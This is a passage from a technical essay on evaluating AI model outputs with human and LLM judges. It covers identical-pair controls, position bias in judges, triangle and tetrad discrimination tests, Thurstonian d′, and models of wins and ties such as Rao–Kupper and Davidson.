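| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 40 | 100% | Wording |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 of 40 | 99% | Wording |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 40 | 26% | Wording |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 1,200 | 51% | Added citations |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0 of 400 | 48% | Added citations |

A judge can pass the first test just by recognising that two strings match. To pass the second, it must decide that a difference doesn't matter, which is much closer to what a developer needs. Judges can do this when the criterion is exact. Usami and colleagues also gave three judges pairs of short programs that produced the same results on every permitted input, and told them to ignore style, length and efficiency. All three called all 96 pairs ties.

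Some false winners result from the order in which the texts are shown. Llama-3.1-8B picked the same slot in both orders for 58 of the 60 reworded pairs, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on position. Zheng and colleagues found the same effect in 2023 when they ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question and showed judges the two answers in both orders. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50 percent and GPT-4 in 30 percent.

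Newer judges have the same problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between closely matched summaries of news articles, with no tie option. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured the summary placed next to the article. Combining an "Equal" option with a prompt to reflect before choosing cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent.

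Randomizing positions keeps position bias from favouring either model, although the bias still adds noise. It does not correct a preference for citations. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 86 percent of the pairs that Zhao and colleagues built from one set of questions. If model A cites sources more often than model B, a judge with this preference will favour A in either order, and testing the judge on identical pairs will not reveal the preference.

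The prompt can also push a judge to pick a winner. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), researchers described two job candidates with the same adjectives in a different order and told chatbots that only one could be interviewed. ChatGPT expressed no preference 2 percent of the time and Gemini 5 percent. A person given the same instruction would probably have picked someone too.

A stricter prompt reduces false preferences but often suppresses real ones too. The strictest prompt that Zhao and colleagues tried produced ties on all the equivalent pairs. They also tested 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one was better supported. Two human annotators agreed on which answer was better in 91 of those pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better-supported answer every time with a plain prompt, but only 11 percent of the time with the strictest one, declaring a tie otherwise. With a milder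 instruction to ignore citation formatting unless it added something substantive, it chose the better-supported answer 91 percent of the time. A judge that declares every pair a tie would pass any test made up of identical pairs, so the control also needs pairs in which one output is known to be better.

There is less evidence on people judging AI outputs. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues in which human assessors scored identical summaries inconsistently. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 21.1 percent for closely matched models on Chatbot Arena. That is within the range that tasters give for identical samples, but it is not a norm for identical outputs, because two evenly matched models can write very different answers.

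### Should raters who fail be removed?

Sung and colleagues describe two uses for identical pairs. Researchers can compare the totals with the main result, as above, or find and exclude people who avoid the "no preference" option. The argument for exclusion is that these people respond to something other than the product, so their votes add noise. Baumgardner and Tatham make a similar case for a related method. Respondents judge the same pair of products twice, and the analyst drops those who contradict themselves. Across 119 tests, the method found 13 significant differences that simpler procedures would have missed. That is encouraging, but the count alone doesn't show that all 13 were real.

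The main objection is that this method excludes many raters. If the developer in the running example gave each of 200 raters one identical pair and removed the 70 percent who named a winner, 60 raters would remain. At the original rates, they would supply about 42 decisive votes. With the same 60 to 40 split, the p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.2. The remaining raters would have to favour A by about 68 to 32 to bring the p-value back to 0.02. Sung and colleagues found that asking about buying rather than liking meant they had to exclude fewer people.

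A single failure is also weak evidence about a rater. In the Thurstonian model, raters with the same τ will sometimes report a difference between identical copies and sometimes not, because their perceptions vary. If so, removing those who happened to fail would discard most of the data without improving the rest. Preliminary results from Lam and colleagues suggest that reliability is not a fixed trait, since even consumers who were consistent within one type of test contradicted themselves across types.

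Excluding raters can also change whom the panel represents. Hasegawa and colleagues had 96 American and 192 Japanese subjects. Based on the average rates, screening them with a single identical pair would have left about 23 Americans and 17 Japanese. The panel would have gone from two thirds Japanese to mostly American.

False preferences do less harm than these losses would. When positions are random, false preferences split evenly between A and B, so they make a real lead harder to detect but don't systematically favour either model. With one-time raters, it is better to keep everyone and use the identical pairs only as a baseline.

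A developer can test paid raters individually if they judge hundreds of pairs, by giving each of them twenty identical pairs over a few weeks. A rater who names a winner in fifteen of the twenty either isn't reading the texts or believes that ties are unwelcome. The developer should ask the rater which it is, clarify the instructions, and remove the rater if nothing changes. The developer should set the cutoff for removal before anyone looks at which model is ahead, and report the result both with and without the removed raters. If an AI judge picks winners between identical texts, the developer should check its prompt and the software that reads its answers before replacing the model.

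## Testing whether raters can tell two outputs apart

Identical pairs show how often raters pick a winner when the outputs are the same. When two outputs differ, a developer also needs to know whether raters can perceive the difference, because if nobody can, any preference is noise. A discrimination test measures this by giving raters a question that has a right answer, such as which of three samples is the odd one out.

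Noise can also hide a real preference. Suppose 20 percent of raters can tell two outputs apart, and 70 percent of those raters prefer A. If the other raters have to choose and pick at random, A gets 54 percent of the votes. *Measuring Simple Preferences* describes this as a bias towards a 50/50 tie. The same total could also come from raters who can all tell the outputs apart but are almost evenly split over which is better.

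Developers can compress a model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), raters compared a 103-billion-parameter model with compressed versions of itself. On one set of prompts, the 8-bit version won an average of 48.6 percent of comparisons across four non-English languages. This near-even split could mean that the raters noticed no difference, or that they noticed one and liked both versions equally.

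A clear preference makes a discrimination test unnecessary, since raters who couldn't tell the outputs apart would not have agreed on a winner. The test is worth running when the votes are close to even, or when the developer hopes that nobody will notice a change. It takes time away from collecting preferences. *Measuring Simple Preferences* found that a session of four paired comparisons usually measured preference more efficiently than a session of two odd-one-out tests and one paired comparison, although the mixed session always gave a better estimate of how well people could discriminate.

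### Four test designs

In the triangle test, the rater gets three samples, two of one product and one of the other, and picks the odd one out. Raters who aren't sure have to guess, so someone who perceives no difference is right 1/3 of the time. The samples can come in six orders, and the experimenter uses each equally often because position affects the answers. In *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980), people given three identical scent strips named the middle one as odd in only 26 of 108 trials.

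In the duo-trio test, the rater first gets a reference sample and then two more, one of which is the same as the reference. The rater must say which one matches, and the chance rate is 1/2.

In the two-alternative forced-choice test (2-AFC), the rater gets one sample of each product and picks the one with more of a named attribute, such as the sweeter drink. The chance rate is again 1/2. The test has the same form as a preference question, but it has a right answer because the experimenter knows which drink has more sugar. The other tests don't require anyone to know in advance how the products differ.

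In the tetrad test, the rater gets four samples, two of each product, and sorts them into two groups of two. There are three ways to do that, so the chance rate is 1/3. The instructions have to be clear about the sorting. *How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test* (2018) tested whether 1,857 untrained people followed them, using colour swatches in a graded order from A to D, with B and C closest together. Someone who sorts the swatches puts A with B and C with D. Someone who looks for the most similar pair picks B and C, and gets the test wrong even though they can tell the colours apart.

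### Two ways to read a score

The guessing model divides raters into discriminators, who always find the right answer, and everyone else, who guesses. If p is the share of discriminators, the expected share of correct answers is p + chance × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

share of discriminators = (correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

If raters get 42 of 100 triangle tests right, the model estimates that 13 percent are discriminators. *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* used this model for its tastings. The model attributes 13 of the 42 correct answers to discriminators and 29 to lucky guesses, but it doesn't identify which raters were guessing. A developer who kept only the raters who passed would therefore keep mostly guessers. To find out who can discriminate, the developer would have to test the same people repeatedly.

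The Thurstonian model estimates d′, the distance between the two products' average perceptions, rather than dividing raters into two groups. When d′ is 0, the two sets of perceptions overlap completely. When d′ is 1, they still overlap a great deal, so the sweeter of two drinks will sometimes taste less sweet.

In a 2-AFC test, the rater is right whenever the two perceptions fall in the correct order, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 76 percent when d′ is 1.

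A duo-trio test requires more. Suppose the product that doesn't match the reference is the sweeter one. If its perception comes out higher than that of the matching sample, the rater will choose correctly only if the perception of the reference falls below the midpoint between them. If the two perceptions come out in the wrong order, the reference must fall above the midpoint. Writing a for Φ(d′/√2) and b for Φ(d′/√6), the chance that the reference falls below the midpoint, we get

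P(correct) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

At a d′ of 1, a is 0.76 and b is 0.66, and the chance of a correct answer is only 58 percent.

Bi and Kuesten (2025), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, supply code that converts scores into d′ for ten test designs. Their examples include scores out of 100 that all give a d′ close to 1:

| Test | Chance rate | Correct out of 100 | Discriminators under the guessing model | Variance of d′ |
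|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1/3 | 42 | 13% | 0.099 |
| Duo-trio | 1/2 | 58 | 16% | 0.114 |
| Tetrad | 1/3 | 49 | 24% | 0.033 |
| 2-AFC | 1/2 | 76 | 52% | 0.038 |

The estimated share of people who can tell the products apart ranges from 13 to 52 percent depending on the test, even though the difference between the products is the same. A figure such as "13 percent of people can tell" therefore means little without the name of the test.

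### Gridgeman's paradox

Food scientists noticed this inconsistency when people who had failed to find the odd sample in a triangle test could still identify the strongest of the same three. It became known as Gridgeman's paradox, after the statistician N. T. Gridgeman. Correcting for guessing can't explain it, because a guesser has a 1/3 chance of being right in both tasks.

This happens because people use the same perceptions differently in different tasks. Suppose a taster perceives the saltiness of two cups of ordinary soup as 0.2 and 1.1 on some scale, and that of a cup of saltier soup as 1.6. The taster will be right if asked to pick the saltiest cup. But to pick the odd one out, the taster looks for the two most similar cups, finds those at 1.1 and 1.6, and wrongly names the cup at 0.2.

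Frijters tested this explanation with 18 employees of a poultry research institute, who smelled paper strips dipped in different concentrations of a scent. They judged sets of three strips, with separate instructions to find the odd, the strongest or the weakest one. For the concentration furthest below the standard, two groups found the odd strip 54 and 57 percent of the time, but people looking for the strongest or weakest strip were correct 80 and 91 percent of the time. Converting these percentages to d′ removed most of the gap. Across all concentrations, d′ rose with the strength of the scent at nearly the same rate under both kinds of instruction, with slopes of 3.90 and 3.56. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between those slopes, but it is good evidence that d′ is more comparable across tests than the percentage correct.

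### How much each test can detect

The designs also differ in precision. With 100 trials and a d′ near 1, the standard error of d′ is about 0.31 for the triangle test and 0.18 for the tetrad. A 95 percent interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6 for the triangle and from 0.6 to 1.3 for the tetrad. The triangle would need about 300 trials to match the tetrad's precision. With three samples per triangle and four per tetrad, raters would taste about 900 samples instead of 400.

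The same underlying difference can therefore be statistically significant in one test and not in another. If no rater could tell the outputs apart, raters would still get 42 or more triangles right by chance about 4 percent of the time, 58 or more duo-trios about 7 percent of the time, and 49 or more tetrads about 0.1 percent of the time.

These comparisons assume that d′ stays the same when raters have more samples to judge, but extra samples may tire them or blur their memories. That was part of the case against the specified tetrad, a version in which raters know which attribute to look for, since 2-AFC needs only two samples and is almost as powerful in theory. However, *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* reports a large experiment in which the specified tetrad was significantly more sensitive than 2-AFC.

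For small differences, naming the attribute matters far more than the number of samples. The running example gave a d′ of about 0.27 on the preference scale. If two products differed by that much in sweetness alone, a 2-AFC test would need about 270 trials for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In a triangle test, raters would be right 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance, and detecting the difference would take about 31,000 trials. A developer who knows what has changed should therefore ask raters about it directly.

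### Showing that two products are similar

A test that finds no difference doesn't show that two outputs are similar, because a panel that is too small will often miss a real difference. For example, in *Text Scores Do Not Establish Performance on Lexically Non-Diagnostic Speech Tasks* (2026), a speech model compressed to an average of 7 bits scored 0.04 points lower than the original on a translation measure, with an interval from −0.38 to +0.26. The paper says that such intervals don't show that the outputs are interchangeable, and that the study had no set margin for deciding whether they were.

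In a similarity test, the experimenter must set that margin, the largest acceptable difference, before collecting data. The experimenter then calculates the score it would produce and concludes that the products are similar only if the actual score is significantly lower. With a limit of 20 percent discriminators, the expected triangle score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 1/3, or about 47 percent correct.

*sensR part2*, a tutorial for a statistics package, gives an example in which raters get 40 of 100 triangles right. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 10 percent of the time, so the result isn't significant evidence of a difference. It isn't significant evidence of similarity either, because if 20 percent of raters were discriminators, 40 or fewer correct answers would still occur about 11 percent of the time. With 80 of 200 correct and a limit of 25 percent discriminators, both tests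 are significant, which is possible because a real difference can be smaller than the limit.

Similarity tests can require large samples. *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination* (Christensen and Brockhoff, 2023), the package's manual, gives an example with 100 triangle tests. The limit on the share of raters who can tell the products apart is 20 percent, and the true share is 10 percent. The test would confirm that the products are within the limit only about 31 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 360 trials. If the products were completely indistinguishable, about 90 trials would be enough for the 20 percent limit and about 340 for a 10 percent limit.

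A limit set in d′ is better than one set as a share of discriminators. A limit of 20 percent discriminators allows a d′ of up to about 1.3 in a triangle test but only 0.36 in a 2-AFC test, so an experimenter could make the standard much looser just by switching to the triangle test.

Even a limit set in d′ can be too loose. By Bi and Kuesten's rule of thumb, a d′ between 0.5 and 1 is small and one above 2 is large, meaning that most people can easily tell the products apart. Yet one of their worked examples counts a product with a d′ of 2.49 as similar to the control because the limit is 3. In a 2-AFC test, people would tell those two products apart 96 percent of the time. The example is meant to illustrate the arithmetic, but it also shows that products can count as "statistically similar" even when people can easily tell them apart.

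Ideally, the limit would be the smallest difference that matters to customers. *Thurstonian-derived models, covariates, and consumer relevance* (2017) describes a strategy by Rousseau for estimating it, though the published studies at that time relied on simulations. An AI developer could look for a past model update that drew no complaints, run the discrimination test on the versions before and after it, and use the resulting d′ as a limit.

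### A triangle test on AI-processed speech

The closest match to the food tests in AI research is Jepsen and Jensen's *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026). They tested four AI systems that remove background noise from speech recordings. They cut 45 recordings to four seconds each and compared the systems' outputs with one another and with the clean original speech. They adjusted the outputs to the same loudness so that raters couldn't tell them apart by volume.

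In the study, 92 volunteers who had passed a headphone check each did a block of 30 triangle tests and a block of 30 preference judgments, in random order. In a triangle test, they heard three versions of the same recording, two of them identical, and picked the odd one. In a preference judgment, they heard two versions and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "No preference".

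Listeners got 1,775 of 2,541 triangles right, or 70 percent. Under the guessing model, that implies about 55 percent discriminators, or a d′ of roughly 2.5, but both figures average over very different cases. Rates ranged from 56 to 83 percent across pairs, and from 34 percent (chance) to 100 percent across individual recordings. A single average for two systems can therefore hide recordings on which nobody hears a difference.

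Listeners stated a preference in 68 percent of the other trials, but pairs that were easy to tell apart did not always have an overall favourite. People could distinguish the output of one system, MambAttention, from clean speech, yet on average they liked the two equally. MambAttention and another system, MeanFlowSE, were the hardest pair to tell apart, but listeners tended to prefer MambAttention. These comparisons between pairs are rough because each pair used a different selection of recordings. The preference test also had no identical pairs, so we don't know how many of the stated preferences were false.

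The study also tested whether automatic quality scores could replace the listeners. The difference in PESQ, a widely used score, had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often people could tell two versions apart. The best of the 20 measures reached a correlation of 0.62, which is useful for choosing recordings to test but too weak to replace the test.

Other speech papers use similar names for different procedures. In a standard ABX test, listeners hear clips A and B, then say which one a third clip, X, matches. For its "ABX preference tests", *MDCTCodec* (2024) instead had listeners judge pairs of clips and reported average preference scores. These scores don't measure whether listeners could tell the clips apart.

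### Adapting the tests to text

There seems to be no published triangle, duo-trio or tetrad test in which people compare AI-written texts. Copying the food procedure directly would be pointless, because a rater who sees two copies of one answer and one copy of another can always tell which two match by comparing the words, even if the answers are equally good and say the same thing.

To be useful, the test has to show whether raters can tell the models apart, rather than the texts. For each prompt, the developer can generate two answers with the original model and one with the compressed model, all at the usual sampling settings, and ask raters which answer came from a different model. In half the trials, the compressed model should generate two answers and the original model one. All three texts will normally differ, so raters can no longer find the odd one out by matching words. If compression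 has changed nothing, each answer is equally likely to seem odd, and the chance rate remains 1/3.

Readers can tell two texts apart without being able to tell what kind of author wrote each one. In the 2026 study *Creating a digital poet*, 50 readers each judged whether six poems, half by established poets and half by an AI model, were written by a human or an AI. They were right 51 percent of the time on average, with an interval from 45 to 57 percent, though no reader would have mistaken one poem for another.

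Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, trained language models to recognise answers from compressed copies of themselves. Given a single answer, the largest model they followed through training identified the precision of the model that wrote it about 38 percent of the time, against a chance rate of 33 percent. When it had to pick the answer written at a given precision, it was right about 61 percent of the time with two answers and 60 percent with three. The trained models could often spot 4-bit compression when they had other answers to compare, but they confused 8-bit answers with the originals. These results are weak evidence about whether an ordinary user would notice compression.

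The researchers corrected the results from each format for guessing and averaged them into a single score, which is convenient for training. Gridgeman's paradox is a reason not to treat that score as a measure of how different the texts are. The researchers also discarded questions on which all three versions gave identical answers. That makes sense for training a judge, but a developer who wants to know how often users will notice compression has to keep those questions. Users can't notice a difference on them, so dropping them would overstate the rate.

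Unlike in food tests such as Frijters's, where people couldn't smell a strip again, readers can go back over a paragraph as often as they like. More reading makes perceptions less variable and so raises d′. The measured d′ will be too high for users who read for thirty seconds if raters spend ten minutes on each set, and too low for a careful lawyer if raters hurry. The developer should give raters about as much time as real users take.

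Texts also differ in many ways at once, while the usual conversion to d′ assumes a single dimension, such as saltiness. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the general case for the triangle test in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*. Each sample produces a point in a space of several dimensions, and the rater names the sample that isn't part of the closest pair. Two answers may seem close because both open with a joke, even if different models wrote them. This makes the odd answer harder to find, so the standard tables will tend to understate the difference between the models. It is safer to report the percentage correct along with the exact task, and to treat any d′ as approximate.

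A score near chance may also mean that the raters lacked skill. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish in which judges identified the AI model correctly in 17 of 36 final verdicts, were wrong in 16 and were undecided in three. The paper notes that the model may have imitated people well or the judges may have lacked skill, and the result can't distinguish between the two. A developer can check the raters' skill by including some triangles with outputs from a much weaker model. If raters can't spot that model either, their failure to spot the compressed model doesn't show that its outputs are close to the original's.

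Even a perfect score may reflect a trivial difference, such as one model using more headings. A 2-AFC test is more informative for a developer worried about a particular kind of error. The developer can take a correct summary of a lease, change the notice date in one copy, show raters both copies with the lease and ask which summary is accurate. If only 55 percent choose correctly, the developer can learn very little from a near-even preference vote between two models about which one gets dates right.

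## Modelling wins and ties together

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so a developer who uses it must first drop or reassign the 60 ties in the running example. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, describes how analysts at the time ignored ties or divided them between the two items, equally or at random. The thesis proposed giving ties a probability of their own. The three best-known models that do so each use two numbers, one for the difference between A and B and one for how readily raters declare a tie.

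### Rao–Kupper: a threshold on the perceived difference

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model starts from the observation that some judges can't perceive small differences. Let d be the difference between the scores of A and B. The rater doesn't see d itself, only an estimate of it that contains some random error. As Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, the rater declares a tie if this estimate is within a threshold of zero, and otherwise votes for the output that seems better. Call the threshold α, and write σ(x) for the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Then

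P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the tie takes the remainder. If α is zero, there are no ties and the model is Bradley–Terry again. With a d of 1, a threshold of 0.5 lowers A's share of the votes from 73 to 62 percent and leaves 18 percent for B and 20 percent for ties.

The model assumes that every rater applies the same threshold to every pair. It also violates Luce's choice axiom, which Bradley–Terry satisfies and which requires the ratio of two outputs' chances of winning to equal the ratio of their strengths. With a d of 1, A's strength is 2.7 times B's, but A wins 3.4 times as often as B with a threshold of 0.5 and 5 times as often with a threshold of 1.5. Decisive votes become more one-sided as the threshold rises because raters then pick a winner only when they perceive a larger difference, and larger perceived differences are more likely to favour the better output.

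### Davidson: a fixed ratio of wins

Davidson's 1970 model keeps the choice axiom. If λA and λB are the strengths of A and B, it requires

P(A wins) / P(B wins) = λA / λB

P(tie) = ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

The square root is the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, and ν sets how common ties are. Since the three chances must add up to 1, they have to be in the proportions λA, λB and ν√(λAλB). Dividing each by their total gives

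P(A wins) = λA / (λA + λB + ν√(λAλB))

and similarly for B and the tie. Because scores are logarithms of strengths, the geometric mean puts the tie at the midpoint between the two scores, moved up or down by a constant. The tie is in effect a third competitor that does best when the other two are evenly matched.

Two equally strong outputs tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. Other sources, including Chen and colleagues, write 2ν where this formula has ν, which halves the reported parameter. The parameter is then the number of ties per decisive vote between equally strong outputs. Anyone comparing published tie parameters needs to check which form each source uses.

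Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that Davidson's model splits into two steps. The rater first decides whether to declare a tie or name a winner, and is more likely to name a winner when the strengths are far apart. Among decisive votes, A wins with probability σ(d), as in Bradley–Terry. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't split this way. The second step is the questionable one, because it implies that, when they name a winner, raters who vote only when confident favour the better output no more often than raters who vote on a hunch.

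### The Thurstonian model: the same threshold with normal errors

The 1959 thesis combined a threshold with normally distributed perceptions, which gives the Thurstonian model already familiar from the identical pairs. With d′ for the distance between the average perceptions and τ for the threshold, its formulas are

P(A wins) = 1 − Φ((τ − d′) / √2)

P(B wins) = Φ((−τ − d′) / √2)

The model makes the same assumptions about the rater as Rao and Kupper's, except for the shape of the curve and the unit of measurement. Like theirs, it does not satisfy the choice axiom.

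### Fitting the running example by hand

With only two items, each model has two unknowns and the data give two independent shares, so we can solve for the unknowns directly. In the running example, A won 42 percent of the 200 comparisons, B won 28 percent and 30 percent were ties.

For Rao–Kupper, we undo the logistic curve by taking the logarithm of the odds:

d − α = ln(0.42 / 0.58) = −0.32

−d − α = ln(0.28 / 0.72) = −0.94

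Subtracting the second line from the first and halving gives d ≈ 0.31. Adding the lines, halving and changing the sign gives α ≈ 0.63.

The counts are enough to fit Davidson's model. The ratio of wins is 84/56, so d = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The tie parameter is 60 / √(84 × 56) ≈ 0.87, or 0.44 if the model is written with a factor of 2 in the tie term.

For the Thurstonian model, we look up the shares in a normal table. A failed to win 58 percent of the time, which corresponds to 0.202, and B won 28 percent of the time, which corresponds to −0.583. Multiplying both by √2 gives

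τ − d′ = 0.286

−τ − d′ = −0.824

and therefore d′ ≈ 0.27 and τ ≈ 0.55.

The table also includes two ways to handle ties with plain Bradley–Terry. An analyst can drop them, which leaves A with 84 of 140 votes, or count each tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 114 of 200.

| Method | Difference between A and B | Tie parameter | Ties expected between equals | A's expected share with no tie option |
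|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.31 | α = 0.63 | 30.7% | 57.7% |
| Davidson | 0.41 | 0.87, or 0.44 with the factor 2 | 30.4% | 60.0% |
| Thurstonian | 0.27 | τ = 0.55 | 30.5% | 57.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, ties dropped | 0.41 | None | None | 60.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ties halved | 0.28 | None | None stated | 57.0% |

### Which gaps are real

The gap between 0.31 and 0.27 is almost entirely due to the models' different units. Near the middle of the two curves, where this example lies, multiplying a Thurstonian figure by about 1.13 converts it to the logistic scale. That turns 0.27 into 0.30 and the threshold of 0.55 into 0.63. The last column of the table has no units, and the two models differ there by a tenth of a percentage point.

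The gap between 0.31 and 0.41 comes from different assumptions about ties. In the threshold models, 60 ties are evidence that raters often perceived little difference, which pulls the estimate towards zero. In Davidson's model, the ties between two items affect only the tie parameter, so the estimate of d is the same as if the analyst had dropped them.

The two kinds of model therefore predict different votes from the 60 undecided raters if there had been no tie button. Under the threshold models, about 31 would have picked A, because perceptions inside the threshold favour the better output only slightly. Davidson's model implies 36 if the choice axiom also holds when the tie option is removed. A developer can test these predictions by asking raters for a guess after each tie, but needs about 300 ties to tell them apart reliably.

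The choice of model matters much less for deciding whether A is ahead at all. In all three models, the estimated difference is about 2.4 times its standard error.

Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, uses a chess example to object to how Davidson's model treats a single pair of players. If one player wins 48 games, loses 24 and draws none, the model rates that player twice as strong as the other. If the same player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the score is still 48 to 24 with half a point per draw, but the model now rates the player four times as strong. Edwards finds it odd that identical scores can imply such different strengths. The Rao–Kupper estimate of the strength ratio changes less, from 2 to about 2.5.

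Whether this is a defect depends on where the ties came from. If a developer adds hundreds of easy prompts that both models answer perfectly, the extra ties provide little information about how the models compare on hard prompts, so it makes sense that the estimate doesn't change. But if raters compared the outputs closely and found little difference, ignoring their ties exaggerates A's lead.

### Dropping ties and halving them

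Dropping ties is harmless if the question is which of two models wins more of the decisive votes, but that is a narrower question than most readers expect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* calls it a best case for telling models apart, because every remaining vote favours one model. Counting ties as half-votes reduced the estimated margins in its data.

Halving has a long history in chess, where the Elo rating system gives half a point for a draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which model of draws this rule implies. If v is the difference between the two ratings on the logistic scale, the implied chances are

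P(A wins) = σ(v)²

P(tie) = 2 × σ(v) × σ(−v)

P(B wins) = σ(−v)²

This is equivalent to taking two independent Bradley–Terry votes for each comparison and recording a tie when they split. It is also Davidson's model with ν fixed at 2 and d equal to 2v. The 0.28 in the table therefore corresponds to 0.56 on Davidson's scale and does not indicate a smaller lead than Davidson's 0.41.

Fixing ν at 2 means that equally strong items are predicted to tie half the time, regardless of the data. For the running example, the implied model predicts 65 wins for A, 98 ties and 37 wins for B, but the actual counts were 84, 60 and 56. Halving therefore predicts the tie rate poorly. Szczecinski and Djebbi found the same in English football, where about a quarter of matches end in a draw. Predictions that used the implied draw rate unchanged did particularly badly. Keeping the ratings and lowering the draw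 parameter only for prediction recovered most of the loss, which suggests the ratings were reasonable.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, take a similar view. They say that halving violates the model's binomial assumption but can work well for estimating strengths. The violation does affect the standard error. Software that treats A's 114 points as 114 wins in 200 two-way votes gives a standard error of 0.143 for the difference, and so a p-value of 0.05. The correct standard error is 0.119, which gives a p-value of 0.02, because scores that include half-points vary less than scores of only zero or one. An analyst who halves ties should calculate the standard error from the three actual outcomes, or by repeatedly resampling the comparisons. In reward learning, halving can also bias the estimates themselves.

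### How little ten judgments say

*Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) describes how to calculate standard errors for the Thurstonian model. Food scientists call a two-way comparison with a "no difference" option the "2-AC protocol". Their *R-companion* to the paper (2023) analyses ten answers: two for one product, two ties and six for the other.

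The same hand calculation gives a d′ of 0.77, nearly three times the figure in the running example, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.27 to 1.86. At the lower end, the product with six votes would seem better only 42 percent of the time, and at the upper end 91 percent. Ten judgments alone therefore can't show which product people prefer, even though one got three times as many votes as the other. The threshold estimate is also imprecise, at 0.42 with a standard error of 0.27.

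A developer can easily end up in this position by splitting a larger set of votes. If the 200 comparisons in the running example are divided evenly among twenty subjects, each subject has ten, and a chart of A's lead by subject would mostly show noise.

### Does the tie button change d′?

A threshold model predicts that adding a tie option will produce ties but leave d′ unchanged, because the option changes the answers people may give and not what they perceive. Braun and colleagues (2004), in *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models*, tested this by having the same people compare samples with and without a "no difference" option. The samples were salt solutions of different strengths and sparkling waters at three levels of carbonation.

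| Samples | d′ without the tie option | d′ with the tie option | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt solutions | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| Sparkling water, pair 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| Sparkling water, pair 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Sparkling water, pair 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The estimates are close, which is good evidence that one scale can serve both formats. This doesn't prove that they are equal, and the tie option gave the lower figure in three of the four comparisons. People were also comparing the strength of a taste or of the bubbles. Choosing an impersonal but complete answer over a kind but incomplete one is more complicated, and a single threshold may not describe that choice as well.

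### Estimation as ordered regression

Hand calculation doesn't work with more than two items, because each item's score must fit all of its comparisons at once. Analysts instead find the scores and tie parameter that make the recorded answers most probable. They can often use general software for ordered answers, because "B is better", "tie" and "A is better" form a scale with the tie in the middle.

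A cumulative model cuts this scale in two places. One cut separates wins for A from everything else, and the other does the same for wins for B. The difference d shifts both cuts by the same amount, and the distance between them sets the tie rate. With a logistic curve this is the Rao–Kupper model, and with a normal curve it is the Thurstonian model, which statisticians call a cumulative probit model. For the running example, a probit program would report cuts at −0.583 and 0.202, as in the hand calculation. Dividing the distance between them by √2 gives τ, and dividing their sum by √2 and changing the sign gives d′.

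An adjacent-categories model compares each answer with its neighbour on the scale. With three answers, this model is Davidson's model. In the running example, the odds of "A is better" against a tie are 84 to 60, or 1.40, and the odds of a tie against "B is better" are 60 to 56, or 1.07. Multiplying the two odds gives the 1.5 from which we calculated d.

Both approaches extend to graded scales. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) applied them to a study in which 30 secretaries compared five typewriter ribbons on a seven-point scale. Under the adjacent-categories model, the odds that a mild preference favoured the best ribbon over the worst were 3.4 to 1. The odds were 3.4 squared, or 11.5, for a moderate preference and 3.4 cubed, or 39, for a strong one. A developer who collects graded answers can use the strong preferences without assigning arbitrary points to each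 grade.

Placing the tie in the middle of the scale suits raters who found two outputs about equally good, but not those who answered "can't tell" because they didn't understand the prompt. Arnaudo and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked AI judges to list the features on which two texts differed. They modelled "not mentioned" as a kind of tie, but it was by far the most common outcome, and they took it to reflect a feature's low salience as much as similarity between the texts. Answers like "can't tell" and "not mentioned" need a category outside the scale.

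Even on suitable data, the software can fail to find best-fitting scores. If an AI model has lost every comparison, lowering its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Butler and Whelan give procedures for detecting such cases before fitting. The alternative is to penalize extreme scores. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes this option and fits Bradley–Terry, Davidson and Rao–Kupper with the same procedure.

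### Adding explanations for the difference

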